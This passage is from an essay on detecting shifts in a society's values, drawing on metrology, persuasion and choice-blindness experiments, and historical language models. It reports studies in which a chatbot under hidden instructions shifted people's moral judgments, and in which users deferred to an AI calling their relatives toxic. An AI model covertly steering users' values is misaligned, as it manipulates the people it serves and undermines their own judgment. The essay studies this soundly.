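The email was useful because the people who wrote it had not formed their view by watching the video, the participant could understand it whatever she thought of pet therapy, and it could change what she did next. A reference for values likewise needs *independence*, *readability* and *authority*.

A reference is independent if whatever moved the evaluators did not also move it. The working standards at the BIPM could not be used to check one another because they had all probably worn down through use. Even the prototypes it had reserved for special use had lost mass, so keeping a reference in reserve does not guarantee independence. Age does not guarantee it either. The makers of the IPK matched it to an older platinum kilogram, which, Davis reports, later turned out to have lost about 430 micrograms in 58 years.

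A reference can miss a shift in the evaluators' values if the same cause changed both. People in another country may be unaffected by a national fashion but still be influenced by an AI adviser that both countries use. Separate groups reflecting on the same moral question may also make correlated errors. An AI system that learns from people's approval is a poor reference if it also influences what they approve of. Micah Carroll and colleagues have modelled this situation mathematically.

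The BIPM kept the IPK independent by hardly ever using it, but that also allowed the working standards to drift unnoticed for up to 22 years. It has since divided its standards into three levels of use so that it can check the more heavily used ones against others with less wear (Stock, 2021, *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*).

A reference is readable if present evaluators can determine its content without reinterpreting it to fit their own values. Even a physical reference needs rules for this. The International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK), a metal cylinder, gathered contamination from the air, so metrologists agreed to define the kilogram as its mass just after cleaning by a fixed procedure. In 2014 the cleaning removed about 17 micrograms, nearly half the error that the weighing then exposed.

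Written values are much easier to misread. If the five evaluators took the charter's 5 to mean what they now call 7, every gap in the table would return to its original size and the table would no longer show the shift. They could do this sincerely, just by reading an old word in its current sense.

A reference has authority when a disagreement with it affects what people do. After the 2014 weighing, the BIPM committed to correcting calibration certificates it had issued over eleven years. The CIPM (2015), the committee that supervises the BIPM, recommended that national laboratories adopt the corrected values, but it left the published results of earlier comparisons between laboratories unchanged.

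An outside reference can also have partial authority. In 2026 the new experiments would have moved the agreed kilogram by 8 micrograms, but the CCM limited the change to 5 to keep the scale stable. A disagreement with the founders' charter could likewise lead to a public inquiry, a delay or a veto. An inquiry might change nothing, but a veto could do much more damage if the founders were wrong, as when a charter written by slaveholders could have blocked abolition.

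## Experiments on whether people notice their values changing

How much people need an outside reference depends on how often they notice changes in their own values without one. Psychologists have tested this by shifting people's stated values, or by misleading them about what they had said, and then checking who noticed.

### Persuasion by a chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, showed 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight moderate wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. For each one, participants rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the case while following hidden instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other four, it chatted about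 something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the cases once more.

| Conversation | People | Average rating before | Just after | After 14–16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

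The chatbot moved judgments by about half a point towards leniency and more than a point towards strictness, and neither shift had faded two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over those two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were small enough to be due to chance. Participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed less consistently.

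The results are harder to interpret because the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. That can't explain the immediate shift, because similar starting ratings barely changed after a conversation about something else. But two weeks later, the high ratings in those control cases had fallen too, so the lasting shift towards leniency is less certain than the immediate one. Some of the effect may also have come from thinking about a case for five minutes, which the control conversations did not require.

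It is also unclear whether participants noticed. Teng and colleagues infer that they did not, because participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but do not report asking anyone whether their judgment had changed or whether the chatbot had tried to change it. Someone could give both chatbots the same rating and still know that one had changed their mind. Knowing about an influence may also not be enough to resist it. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's views on social issues even after a warning about the bias.

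These changes also may not have been corruption. The chatbot had instructions to raise relevant considerations, such as the wrongdoer's motives or the foreseeable harm. A participant might still approve of the new rating after much longer reflection.

### Moral advice in ordinary chatbot use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for distorted value judgments outside the laboratory. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They count a value judgment as distorted if it is not authentic to the person's values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might give in to unconscious pressure from an AI and decide that economic needs should come first.

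A transcript seldom reveals what the user valued beforehand, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion instead, by looking for users who handed their moral judgments over to the AI. In mild cases, the user occasionally asked for its opinion on values. In moderate cases, the user regularly let it decide what was right, perhaps asking whether they were a good person. In severe cases, the user relied on it systematically and might say they trusted only its ethical guidance.

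Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Typically, users asked whether they were in the wrong, the chatbot called someone in their life toxic or manipulative, and the users accepted that judgment, rarely pushing back.

In this sample, Sharma and colleagues found no user who had demonstrably adopted a distorted value judgment, but they could have found one only if the user had recognised the distortion and said so in the same conversation. Some users did express regret, saying things like "it wasn't me", but this was about messages the AI had drafted and they had sent to partners or relatives. Users who had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, mostly went on believing them.

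In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favorably than average. They might have approved because the advice was good, or because they had taken on the AI's values and now judged its advice by them. It is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone, because users judged the advice only by the values they held when they rated it.

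### Reversed answers

Earlier experiments tested awareness more directly. People show *choice blindness* when they fail to notice that what they have received differs from what they chose. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested for it in moral opinions by surveying 160 people walking through a park. Participants rated their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9, and the experimenter then asked them to read out and explain three of their answers. By then, a slip of paper had come off the first page, exposing versions of two of those statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now saw their own mark agreeing that governments should.

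Participants failed to notice 53 percent of the reversals, and 69 percent of participants missed at least one. Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as noticed even if the participant said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Many participants defended the view they had just rejected. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and all agreed that 53 percent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original position at least once.

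Participants noticed reversals more often when they had stronger opinions on the statement, but even when they had chosen an end of the scale, they missed nearly a third. People who said they held strong moral views in general did no better than others. Hall and colleagues resist concluding that participants who missed reversals had no real opinions or that the survey had measured them badly, because the statements covered prominent public issues and the survey was much like any other.

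The earlier study ended with the experimenters explaining the trick, so it could not show whether the false answers changed anyone's views for long. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues waited a week before telling 140 participants at Lund University about the trick. A tablet had moved two of each participant's answers to the other side of a 100-point scale. Half the participants only had to read out their answers, while the others also had to explain them.

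Participants accepted about half the altered answers as their own. When they answered the same questions again a few minutes later, 73 percent of their new answers on those issues were on the opposite side of the scale from their original answers. A week later, 41 percent were still on the opposite side, compared with 12 percent for unaltered answers. The immediate shift was larger for participants who had explained the false answers, so giving reasons seems to have helped persuade them. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings.

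These percentages overstate how much the trick would change a typical opinion, because people were more likely to accept a false answer when they had felt unsure of the original. A fairer comparison uses every altered answer, including those participants corrected, because the tablet chose at random which to alter. By that measure, the trick moved opinions by about 13 points at first and by fewer than 5 a week later. The effect may fade completely in other areas. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) used pictures of faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, and Strandberg and colleagues report that the resulting change in preferences had disappeared after a week.

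Later experiments on political opinions also found choice blindness, but detection rates varied widely. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tested 56 people in Buenos Aires and thousands more online before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Pärnamets reported a study of who notices, with 118 participants. *Depolarizing American voters* reports two experiments in the United States with very different results.

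| Experiment | Altered answers that participants noticed or corrected |
|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | 47% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, first experiment | 48% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in person | 40% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | 45% |
| Pärnamets | 58% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, first experiment | 12% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, second experiment | 41% |

The gap between the American experiments may be partly because the first used a paper survey and a magic trick. People know that computers go wrong, but few have seen the answers on a paper form change. If participants assumed the form was accurate, they had to believe either that the answers were theirs or that they had made several large mistakes.

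The Argentine study also found a limit to the effect. After altering people's answers, the experimenters told them that their opinions matched those of the candidate they opposed. None of the 56 people tested in person changed their intended vote, and online the treated group switched no more often than chance would explain. Participants also noticed altered answers more often on issues central to their side's case, such as corruption for opposition voters, so people may be harder to fool about the commitments they use most.

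Neither Hall and colleagues nor Strandberg and colleagues gave participants arguments for the altered answers. Participants who accepted these answers trusted a false record of their views over their own memory, and many then came up with arguments for them. A record of earlier values could therefore do harm if someone had tampered with it.

### Misremembered attitudes

Persuasion can also change what people remember having thought. PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes a 1973 experiment in which the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students about several social issues, including whether busing children to other schools would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later, students who shared a view on busing met in groups to discuss it. In each group, someone secretly working for the experimenters argued for the other side and changed the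 group's opinion.

Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers. A control group that had not joined the discussions remembered theirs fairly accurately. The students whose views had changed remembered their old opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been, and on average those who had supported busing recalled having opposed it. They generally did not think the discussion had changed their minds.

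Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, cites a 1970 study by Bem and McConnell in which people also recalled their earlier attitudes as similar to their current ones, even when those attitudes had just changed. One possible explanation is that people infer what they used to think partly from what they think now. If so, someone whose values have drifted may believe they have hardly changed. A *snapshot*, meaning a record of values that nobody has altered since it was made, would not depend on that person's memory.

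### Judgments that widen as cases grow rare

People can also change how they apply a moral word without changing their minds about what it means. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, asked people to pick out the blue dots from a long series ranging from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, participants began calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened with threatening faces, and when clearly unethical research proposals became less common, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the dot experiments, the effect persisted even when the experimenters warned participants about it or paid them to stay consistent.

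This could make moral progress hard to see, because people who had removed the worst wrongs might count lesser ones as equally serious and think nothing had improved. Stricter judgment isn't necessarily corruption, since a society with fewer grave wrongs might reasonably pay more attention to minor ones. But the participants had the same task throughout, and their answers changed with the mix of cases, which gave them no reason to judge any particular case differently.

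*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that the widening depended on a lack of feedback. When participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, they became less willing to apply the label as cases grew rare. Experimenters can supply the correct answer for a coloured dot, but for a disputed moral case they would first have to choose a standard.

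### Response shift and the then-test

Researchers who study patients' quality of life have long had to deal with changing standards. Someone who becomes seriously ill may later rate their life as highly as before, although their health is much worse. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz described three changes that can produce such a *response shift*. The patient may have a new standard for what counts as a good score, may value different things (such as family more than career), or may have a new idea of what quality of life includes.

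The *then-test* is meant to detect a change in the patient's standard. After treatment, patients rate their present state and also re-rate their state before treatment, using the standard they have now. Suppose a patient rated her quality of life as 5 out of 10 both before and after treatment, but now says her earlier state was a 3. Researchers would usually conclude that she had improved by two points, but that her standard had also risen by two points, which hid the improvement.

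But this calculation assumes that she remembers her earlier state correctly. If she remembers it as worse than it was, perhaps because she expects treatment to have helped, she could also give it a 3 without having changed her standard at all. The then-test gives researchers one number to explain with two unknowns:

re-rating − original rating = change in standard + error in memory

They can't work out either unknown without more evidence about the other. The test also relies on the kind of memory that failed in Goethals and Reckman's experiment, where people's present views altered what they remembered.

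The problem is worse for values. A patient's earlier pain is distinct from the standard she now uses to rate it, but someone who re-rates their earlier values by their present ones can only report what they now think of their former self. A man who has come to care less about strangers may remember his old generosity accurately and call it naive. His answer would show that he disagrees with his former self, but not which of them is right.

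### Internal warning signs

People might have some sign that their values are changing even when they can't say what has changed. In the large Argentine experiment, Rieznik and colleagues asked online participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When participants failed to correct an altered answer, their average confidence in it was 74, compared with 80 for unaltered answers that expressed similarly mild opinions. Something may have seemed slightly wrong to them, but not enough to make them object.

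A six-point drop would be hard to notice in oneself. It also appeared when the answer on the screen conflicted with one the participant had given minutes earlier. A gradual change would involve no sudden conflict, and people who sincerely held a new value might be fully confident in it.

Conflict among a person's values could give an earlier warning. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 7,126 children and adolescents, in thirteen samples from six countries, about their values between two and six times. It used Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbours, such as independence and excitement, tend to go together, while opposites, such as independence and conformity, tend to conflict. A child who rates two opposites as equally important, or two neighbours very differently, has incoherent values by this measure.

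Children with less coherent values at the start generally changed their values more afterwards. Daniel and colleagues measured incoherence both against Schwartz's circle and against the usual pattern of values in each child's own sample. Departure from the circle correlated with later change at 0.15 to 0.20 on average, depending on how they measured change. Departure from the sample's pattern correlated more strongly, at 0.29 to 0.40. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in how much children changed.

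The measure doesn't show whether a change was for the worse, and growing up may involve many good changes that begin in confusion. Careless answers could also account for part of the link, because a child who answered at random would look incoherent at first and seem to have changed later. Daniel and colleagues chose young people because adults' values change much more slowly, so the finding may not apply to adults.

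Incoherence would be an even less reliable sign of a shared shift. The better predictor compares each child with their peers, so if everyone's values became incoherent in the same way, nobody would stand out. Schwartz's circle is a fixed standard, but it predicted change less well. Values can also change a lot while staying coherent. In Dearnaley's story of a society that edits its own nature, each new set of values might be coherent.

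### Shifts across a whole society

These experiments could reveal a change because researchers unaffected by it had a record of the original answers. Hall and colleagues knew which statements they had reversed, and Teng and colleagues had everyone's first ratings. No experiment has tested what happens when the researchers' values change along with the participants'. Those researchers might still have the old answers but see nothing worrying in the difference.

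The experiments that changed adults' opinions also followed them for two weeks at most. Participants went home to friends and relatives whose views had not changed and who might have remembered what the participants used to say. If those people's views had changed too, they might have confirmed the participants' false memories of their earlier opinions. Goethals and Reckman came closest to testing this, because each group of students changed its view together. But they did not compare these students with others who were persuaded individually, so their results cannot show whether agreement within the group made it harder to remember earlier opinions.

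Events sometimes change many people's values at once. Daniel and colleagues note, for instance, that researchers have found value changes in adults after terrorist attacks, though such changes can reverse. Surveys before and after an attack can measure the change, but to find out whether people noticed it, researchers would also have to ask them how they thought their values had changed.

Experimenters could not ethically change a whole society's values to see whether it noticed, but they might try to simulate a society. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave AI models about 1,200 characters to play, based on real people's answers to the World Values Survey, and had them discuss topics such as retirement ages and automation. More than half the characters failed from the start to express their assigned values, while only 2 to 7 percent drifted after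 repeated conversations. Two of the three models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may play their characters better. Researchers would still need evidence from real people that the characters notice or overlook changes in their values as humans do.

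## Archived records of earlier values as a reference

A society could archive a record of its values and compare later values with it, much as the experimenters did with people's original answers. Different kinds of records vary in how independent they are and how easy they are to read.

### Four kinds of snapshot

In *repeated surveys*, researchers ask samples of the same population the same questions years apart. The World Values Survey has done this in seven waves since 1981. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each country. The answers are easy to compare, but they cover only the topics researchers thought to ask about.

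Texts and laws cover far more than polls do, including questions no pollster asked. But readers must infer how the writers would have answered a given question, and words change meaning over time. Laws also show what lawmakers enacted, which may not be what most people wanted.

*Historical language models* are trained only on text from before a chosen date. They can answer questions that no writer of the period addressed, but their answers are predictions from the surviving text, not anyone's actual opinion.

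*Preserved minds* are hypothetical. If people could revive a preserved brain, or run a copy of it on a computer, they could ask that person follow-up questions and correct their own misunderstandings. Living witnesses can already answer such questions, but *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that later experience has shaped how they remember the past. New experience would start to change a revived person in the same way as soon as they woke. Keeping them ignorant of what had happened since would protect their independence, but it would also treat a person as a measuring instrument.

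| Snapshot | Threats to independence | Limits on readability |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys | Changed wording, translation or sampling | No answers to questions nobody asked |
| Texts and laws | Later editing, selection and wrong dates | Old words and indirect evidence |
| Historical language models | Later text in the training data; tuning with modern models | Fluent answers that may be invented or exaggerated |
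| Preserved minds | Everything learned after waking | Few, if the person cooperates |

The more independent an archived record is of the present, the harder it tends to be to interpret. A sealed survey has no contact with the present, but evaluators can't ask it what its answers meant. They could ask a mind or model that can hold a conversation, but it would have to learn something about them to do so, which would make it less independent.

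### A comparison, step by step

Suppose a country wants to find out in 2046 whether its people care less about strangers than they did in 2026.

The archive should fix its questions in 2026, before anyone knows what will change. Analysts choosing them in 2046 might favour, even unintentionally, questions that make the values of 2046 look good. The wording also has to make sense at both dates. Yakura and colleagues looked for old poll questions that people would understand both in 1930 and today. They excluded questions of fact, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, because a change in the answers would reflect medical research rather than morals. A 1936 question mentioned "the birth control movement", which few people would now recognise, so they asked instead about married couples limiting the number of their children. They kept 41 of more than 400 candidate questions.

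The country should then seal the answers, along with the exact wording, translations and sampling method. Archivists can keep copies in several places and publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. This matters because participants in the choice-blindness experiments often accepted falsified records of their own opinions.

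In 2046, interviewers put the same questions to a new sample drawn in the same way. The World Values Survey reuses its earlier translations for repeated questions, so that a new translator's choices do not look like a change in opinion. Analysts should compare the full spread of answers, because opinion can move a long way while the most popular answer stays the same. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Bangladesh, where people rated army rule as a way of governing the country.

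| Answer | 1996 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% |

"Very bad" was the most common answer both times, but the share of people who thought army rule was good rose from 7 to 39 percent. Saha and colleagues measure such shifts with the Wasserstein distance, which shows how far answers have moved along the scale. For each option except the last, they add up the share of people who chose that option or an earlier one, and find how much this total changed between the two years. In Bangladesh the totals changed by 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 percentage points. The average is about 25 points, which gives a distance of 0.25, where 0 means no change and 1 means everyone moved from one end of the answer scale to the other.

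Saha and colleagues calculated this distance for 10,360 pairs of surveys from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. About a quarter of the pairs had a distance of 0.03 or less, and just under 4 percent reached 0.20. The most common answer stayed the same in 68 percent of the pairs with a distance above 0.03.

Under this procedure, the country cannot improve a badly chosen question without losing the comparison. It may also have asked about the wrong things, since people who wrote a survey in 1981 could hardly have known which values would be under pressure in 2026.

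### Whether the questions still mean the same

If average concern for strangers fell from 7 to 5, people might care less, or they might understand the question differently. The then-test, which asks patients to re-rate their earlier health, has a similar ambiguity. Survey researchers have two methods for addressing this problem that do not depend on memory.

One is to test for *measurement invariance*, which means that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way at both dates. Researchers ask several questions about one underlying value and assume that each answer depends on it as follows:

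answer to question *i* = τ*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ* × *v* + error

Here *v* is how strongly the person holds the value, λ*ᵢ* is how much the answer responds to it, and τ*ᵢ* is the answer's baseline. Researchers first check that the same questions group together at both dates, then that each λ has stayed the same, and then that each τ has. They can treat a difference between the averages as a difference in the value only if all three hold.

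Suppose the questions are about foreign charities, lost tourists and refugees, with λs of 1, 0.5 and 1. If concern for strangers falls by two units, the answers should fall by 2, 1 and 2. If the answer about refugees falls by 4 instead, something else has changed too, perhaps which refugees people have in mind. Researchers can exclude that question and compare the answers to the other two.

But the test misses a change that affects every question in proportion. If each baseline rises by λ*ᵢc*, where *c* is any fixed amount, then

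(τ*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢc*) + λ*ᵢv* = τ*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*(*v* + *c*)

The answers look the same as they would if the baselines had not changed and the value had risen by *c*. Comparing the questions with one another can reveal peculiarities of individual questions but not a shift they all share. Evaluators who can compare themselves only with one another have the same limit.

*Anchoring vignettes*, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced in the early 2000s, provide a fixed reference point from outside the set. Interviewers describe fictional people and ask respondents to rate them on the same scale they use to rate themselves. For example, a respondent might rate how much each person cares about strangers, from 1 to 10.

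| Person rated | 2026 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent | 6 | 6 |
| Ana, who gives a day's wages a year to a foreign charity | 4 | 6 |
| Ben, who gives a tenth of his income | 7 | 8 |

Respondents rate their concern for strangers a 6 in both years, but they place themselves well above Ana in 2026 and level with her in 2046. On the scale people used in 2026, they have fallen to about 4. The raw ratings don't show this decline because people also became more generous with high ratings. In an early application, King and colleagues found that Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but that the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the same fictional people.

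The method assumes that respondents rate themselves by the standard they apply to Ana and Ben, and that people at both dates understand the stories the same way. The second assumption can easily fail when the method is used to measure values. Interviewers must ask how much Ana cares, not whether she gives enough, because the answer to the second question depends on the values they are trying to measure. Even then, people could understand the stories differently if those in 2046 thought of caring as a feeling that has little to do with money.

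### Language models trained only on old text

No one took opinion polls in 1850, and we can't put new questions to people who lived then. Several groups have built historical language models partly to fill this gap. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States.

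Later text can get past such a cutoff because library catalogues misdate some documents and old books may have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues wrote a program to detect anachronisms and used it to filter the collection, but an earlier version of talkie still gave details of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The current version can still give some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Scanning can also introduce errors. Older software garbles the text, while newer AI-based software sometimes inserts modern facts.

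Leaked facts are relatively easy to find because they have dates, but leaked attitudes may contain no modern word or name. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and acknowledges that later writing can escape the filters if it avoids modern vocabulary and dates. After training, Kocur found 90 documents that were certainly later, most of them translations still in copyright. A recent translation of an old novel may carry some of the translator's moral vocabulary.

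Later values can also enter through tuning. A newly trained model only continues text, so developers must train it further to answer questions. Levine and colleagues began with examples drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. Then they had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge how well talkie followed a range of requests, and trained talkie towards the responses the judge preferred. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations between itself and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

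The judge was supposed to rate how well talkie followed instructions, not its morals. But a model trained towards a judge's preferences can pick up any quality the judge rewards. After this stage, one version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites, and Levine and colleagues accept that the method inevitably makes its behaviour anachronistic. If the judge also favoured answers with a gentler moral tone, talkie's values would have moved towards the present, and a later comparison would understate how far people had changed. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use historical models as the judges.

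In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep present-day influence out of the tuning of their model, TypewriterLM. They tuned it on answers that could contain only words from a particular passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the". This kept out modern vocabulary, but present-day judgment still affected the tuning data, because Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers and an AI judge chose which answers to keep.

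A model's cutoff also does not establish which year's views it reflects. The historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860, as he reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*. One response named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the American president. Anyone who took talkie's views for those of 1930 might mistake changes that happened before 1930 for later ones.

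Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, used old text for a different purpose. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes, so they want AI to learn how values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and made models to stand in for the people of each century from the 13th to the 21st. The models serve three tasks:

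- In *PG-Follow*, an AI system receives information about people's preferences century by century and must keep its own values close to theirs.
- In *PG-Predict*, it must come close to the values of later centuries before it has seen them.
- In *PG-Coevolve*, influence runs both ways. The AI learns from the simulated people, who are then trained on its output, and the score depends on how their values compare with the actual course of history.

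ProgressGym's models are weak snapshots of earlier values because Qiu and colleagues built them by adapting Llama 3, which had already learned from recent text. They also used GPT-4 to pick the "value-neutral" conversations that taught the models to answer questions, so what counted as neutral depended on a model from the 2020s. The scoring of the last two tasks gives more credit for resembling later centuries, and so treats later values as better. If values had decayed over some period, a system could score well by anticipating the decay.

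Many of these faults come from building a snapshot long after the period it records. A model trained in 2026 and stored unchanged could not contain text from 2046, and tuning that reflected the attitudes of 2026 would be less of a problem. Such a model need not cost much, since Kocur trained three small models for about $104 in total. But it would preserve its developers' choices along with the public's values, and it might reflect values older than those of its own time. When Saha and colleagues asked six modern models to predict a country's survey answers without naming a year, the predictions fitted the newest survey best in fewer than half of cases.

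### How well models represent the past

An ordinary modern model may not reliably show what people used to think, though asking one would be simpler than consulting archived records. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. A program trained to date prose placed most of the results in the 21st century, even when GPT-4o had seen twenty examples of period writing.

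Further training on period text worked better. An adapted version of GPT-4o-mini fooled the dating program, so Underwood and colleagues turned to expert readers. They showed the readers one real answer to a question alongside three from models and asked them to pick the real one. The readers chose correctly 56 percent of the time and picked the adapted model's answer 30 percent of the time. Random guessing would have picked each answer 25 percent of the time. The experts found it hard to judge answers one at a time, partly because they could not agree on how much prejudice to expect from a writer of 1914. This is a problem for any reader of an archive, since people who misjudge how the past sounded may also misjudge how far values have changed.

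Newer models imitate period writers more convincingly. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions compiled from 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Some require facts, and others require a passage that a particular sort of writer might have produced, such as an Indian nationalist historian in 1922. On the passages, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. GPT-4o scored 26 and the tuned version of talkie scored 33.

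The ranking changed when Underwood and colleagues measured how probable each model found the genuine answer compared with false or anachronistic ones. This test works only on models whose internal probabilities can be inspected. Talkie did best, picking the genuine answer in 25 percent of the writing tasks, against 14 percent for a model of the same design that Levine's team had trained on modern web text. This test matters more for a snapshot of values, because a chatbot can succeed at the writing task by producing one plausible Victorian opinion, but comparing values requires knowing how common each opinion was. Underwood and colleagues judged that no model was yet accurate enough to be a firm foundation for such research.

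The remaining errors could distort a comparison in either direction. Underwood and colleagues found that the best writers among the models exaggerate whatever now seems strange about the past, such as by making female characters too pious, which would overstate how much values changed. Saha and colleagues found errors that would understate it when they asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict survey answers for two different years. Where opinion had shifted, the predictions for both years usually resembled the answers from just one of them, and each prediction matched its own year best in only 9 to 15 percent of cases. Naming the year in the question hardly helped. Modern models therefore can't replace the surveys, even for recent decades.

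### Conversations with a model of 1930

Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 adults in Britain and the United States to talk either to talkie, a historical model, or to a modern model, GPT-5.5. Participants guessed how their model would judge practices such as spanking children or a married woman taking a paid job, and learned after each guess how close they had come.

People commonly believe that morality has declined, although decades of surveys asking people about the morals of their own time show little change. Participants in one study began with this belief too. Before and after the intervention, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people today, and people a century ago, valued being kind, honest and good.

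| Rating of people 100 years ago | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to talkie | 5.49 | 4.66 |
| Talked to GPT-5.5 | 5.54 | 5.39 |

The group that talked to talkie rated the past lower, which erased the decline they had perceived. Their ratings of people today hardly changed, and they were not much more likely than the other group to say they had reconsidered their own values. So the encounter corrected a flattering picture of the past, but participants mostly judged the old values by their present ones. People whose values had been corrupted might judge the archive the same way, and become more satisfied with themselves after reading it.

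The experiment cannot show that the cutoff itself caused the effect, because the models also differed in style and ability, and participants knew which kind they had. Yakura and colleagues measured the change only minutes later. They also chose contested topics, and the two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. A participant who disliked talkie's view of interracial marriage may have rated the whole era as less kind.

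It is also unclear whether talkie represented the views of its era. Yakura and colleagues compared its verdicts on eight of the topics with the oldest available Gallup polls, some of which were taken decades after 1930. The verdicts matched the polls on five topics, one more than expected by chance.

### Whose values the archive holds

Better training cannot recover opinions that nobody wrote down or kept. Breen asked 70 copies of talkie to describe themselves, and the descriptions were overwhelmingly of men, often living in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. Underwood and colleagues sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and works published in Bombay, Madras and Tokyo. They still warn that published writing mainly reflects elite experience, and that testing a model of ordinary people in 1850 would require quite different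 evidence.

Such gaps can make values appear to have changed when they didn't. Suppose most poor people in 1850 opposed some practice but few of them could publish, while their grandchildren opposed it equally and wrote for newspapers. The archive would appear to show growing opposition, when only the set of people on record had changed. Surveys can partly correct for groups with too few respondents by giving those respondents more weight, but this is impossible for people who left no record.

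Kocur's Polish models show that a selective archive can preserve hostile stereotypes. About four fifths of their training text came from one institution's collection, and most of the documents were periodical issues. When prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the medium-sized model continued with a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of hostile journalism. The largest model produced text in the tone of a population study, with invented and contradictory statistics about foreign Jews.

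That prompt invited the subject, so Kocur also gave the largest model 2,577 neutral openings. About 12 percent of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged 3 to be prejudiced, too few to estimate a rate precisely. Five modern AI models applied the same written criterion to a slightly different set, and the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest. Present evaluators can therefore disagree widely about what an archive contains, even before judging whether its values were better or worse than their own.

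Kocur left the prejudice in because removing it would have made the models less useful for historical research. Removing it would also have altered the record to fit present values, so the snapshot would no longer have been independent of them. But the models record how Polish periodicals wrote about Jews and contain little of what Galician Jews wrote in Yiddish about themselves or their neighbours. A comparison with these models would therefore leave out the people with the most reason to object to the values of the time.

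### Evidence of movement

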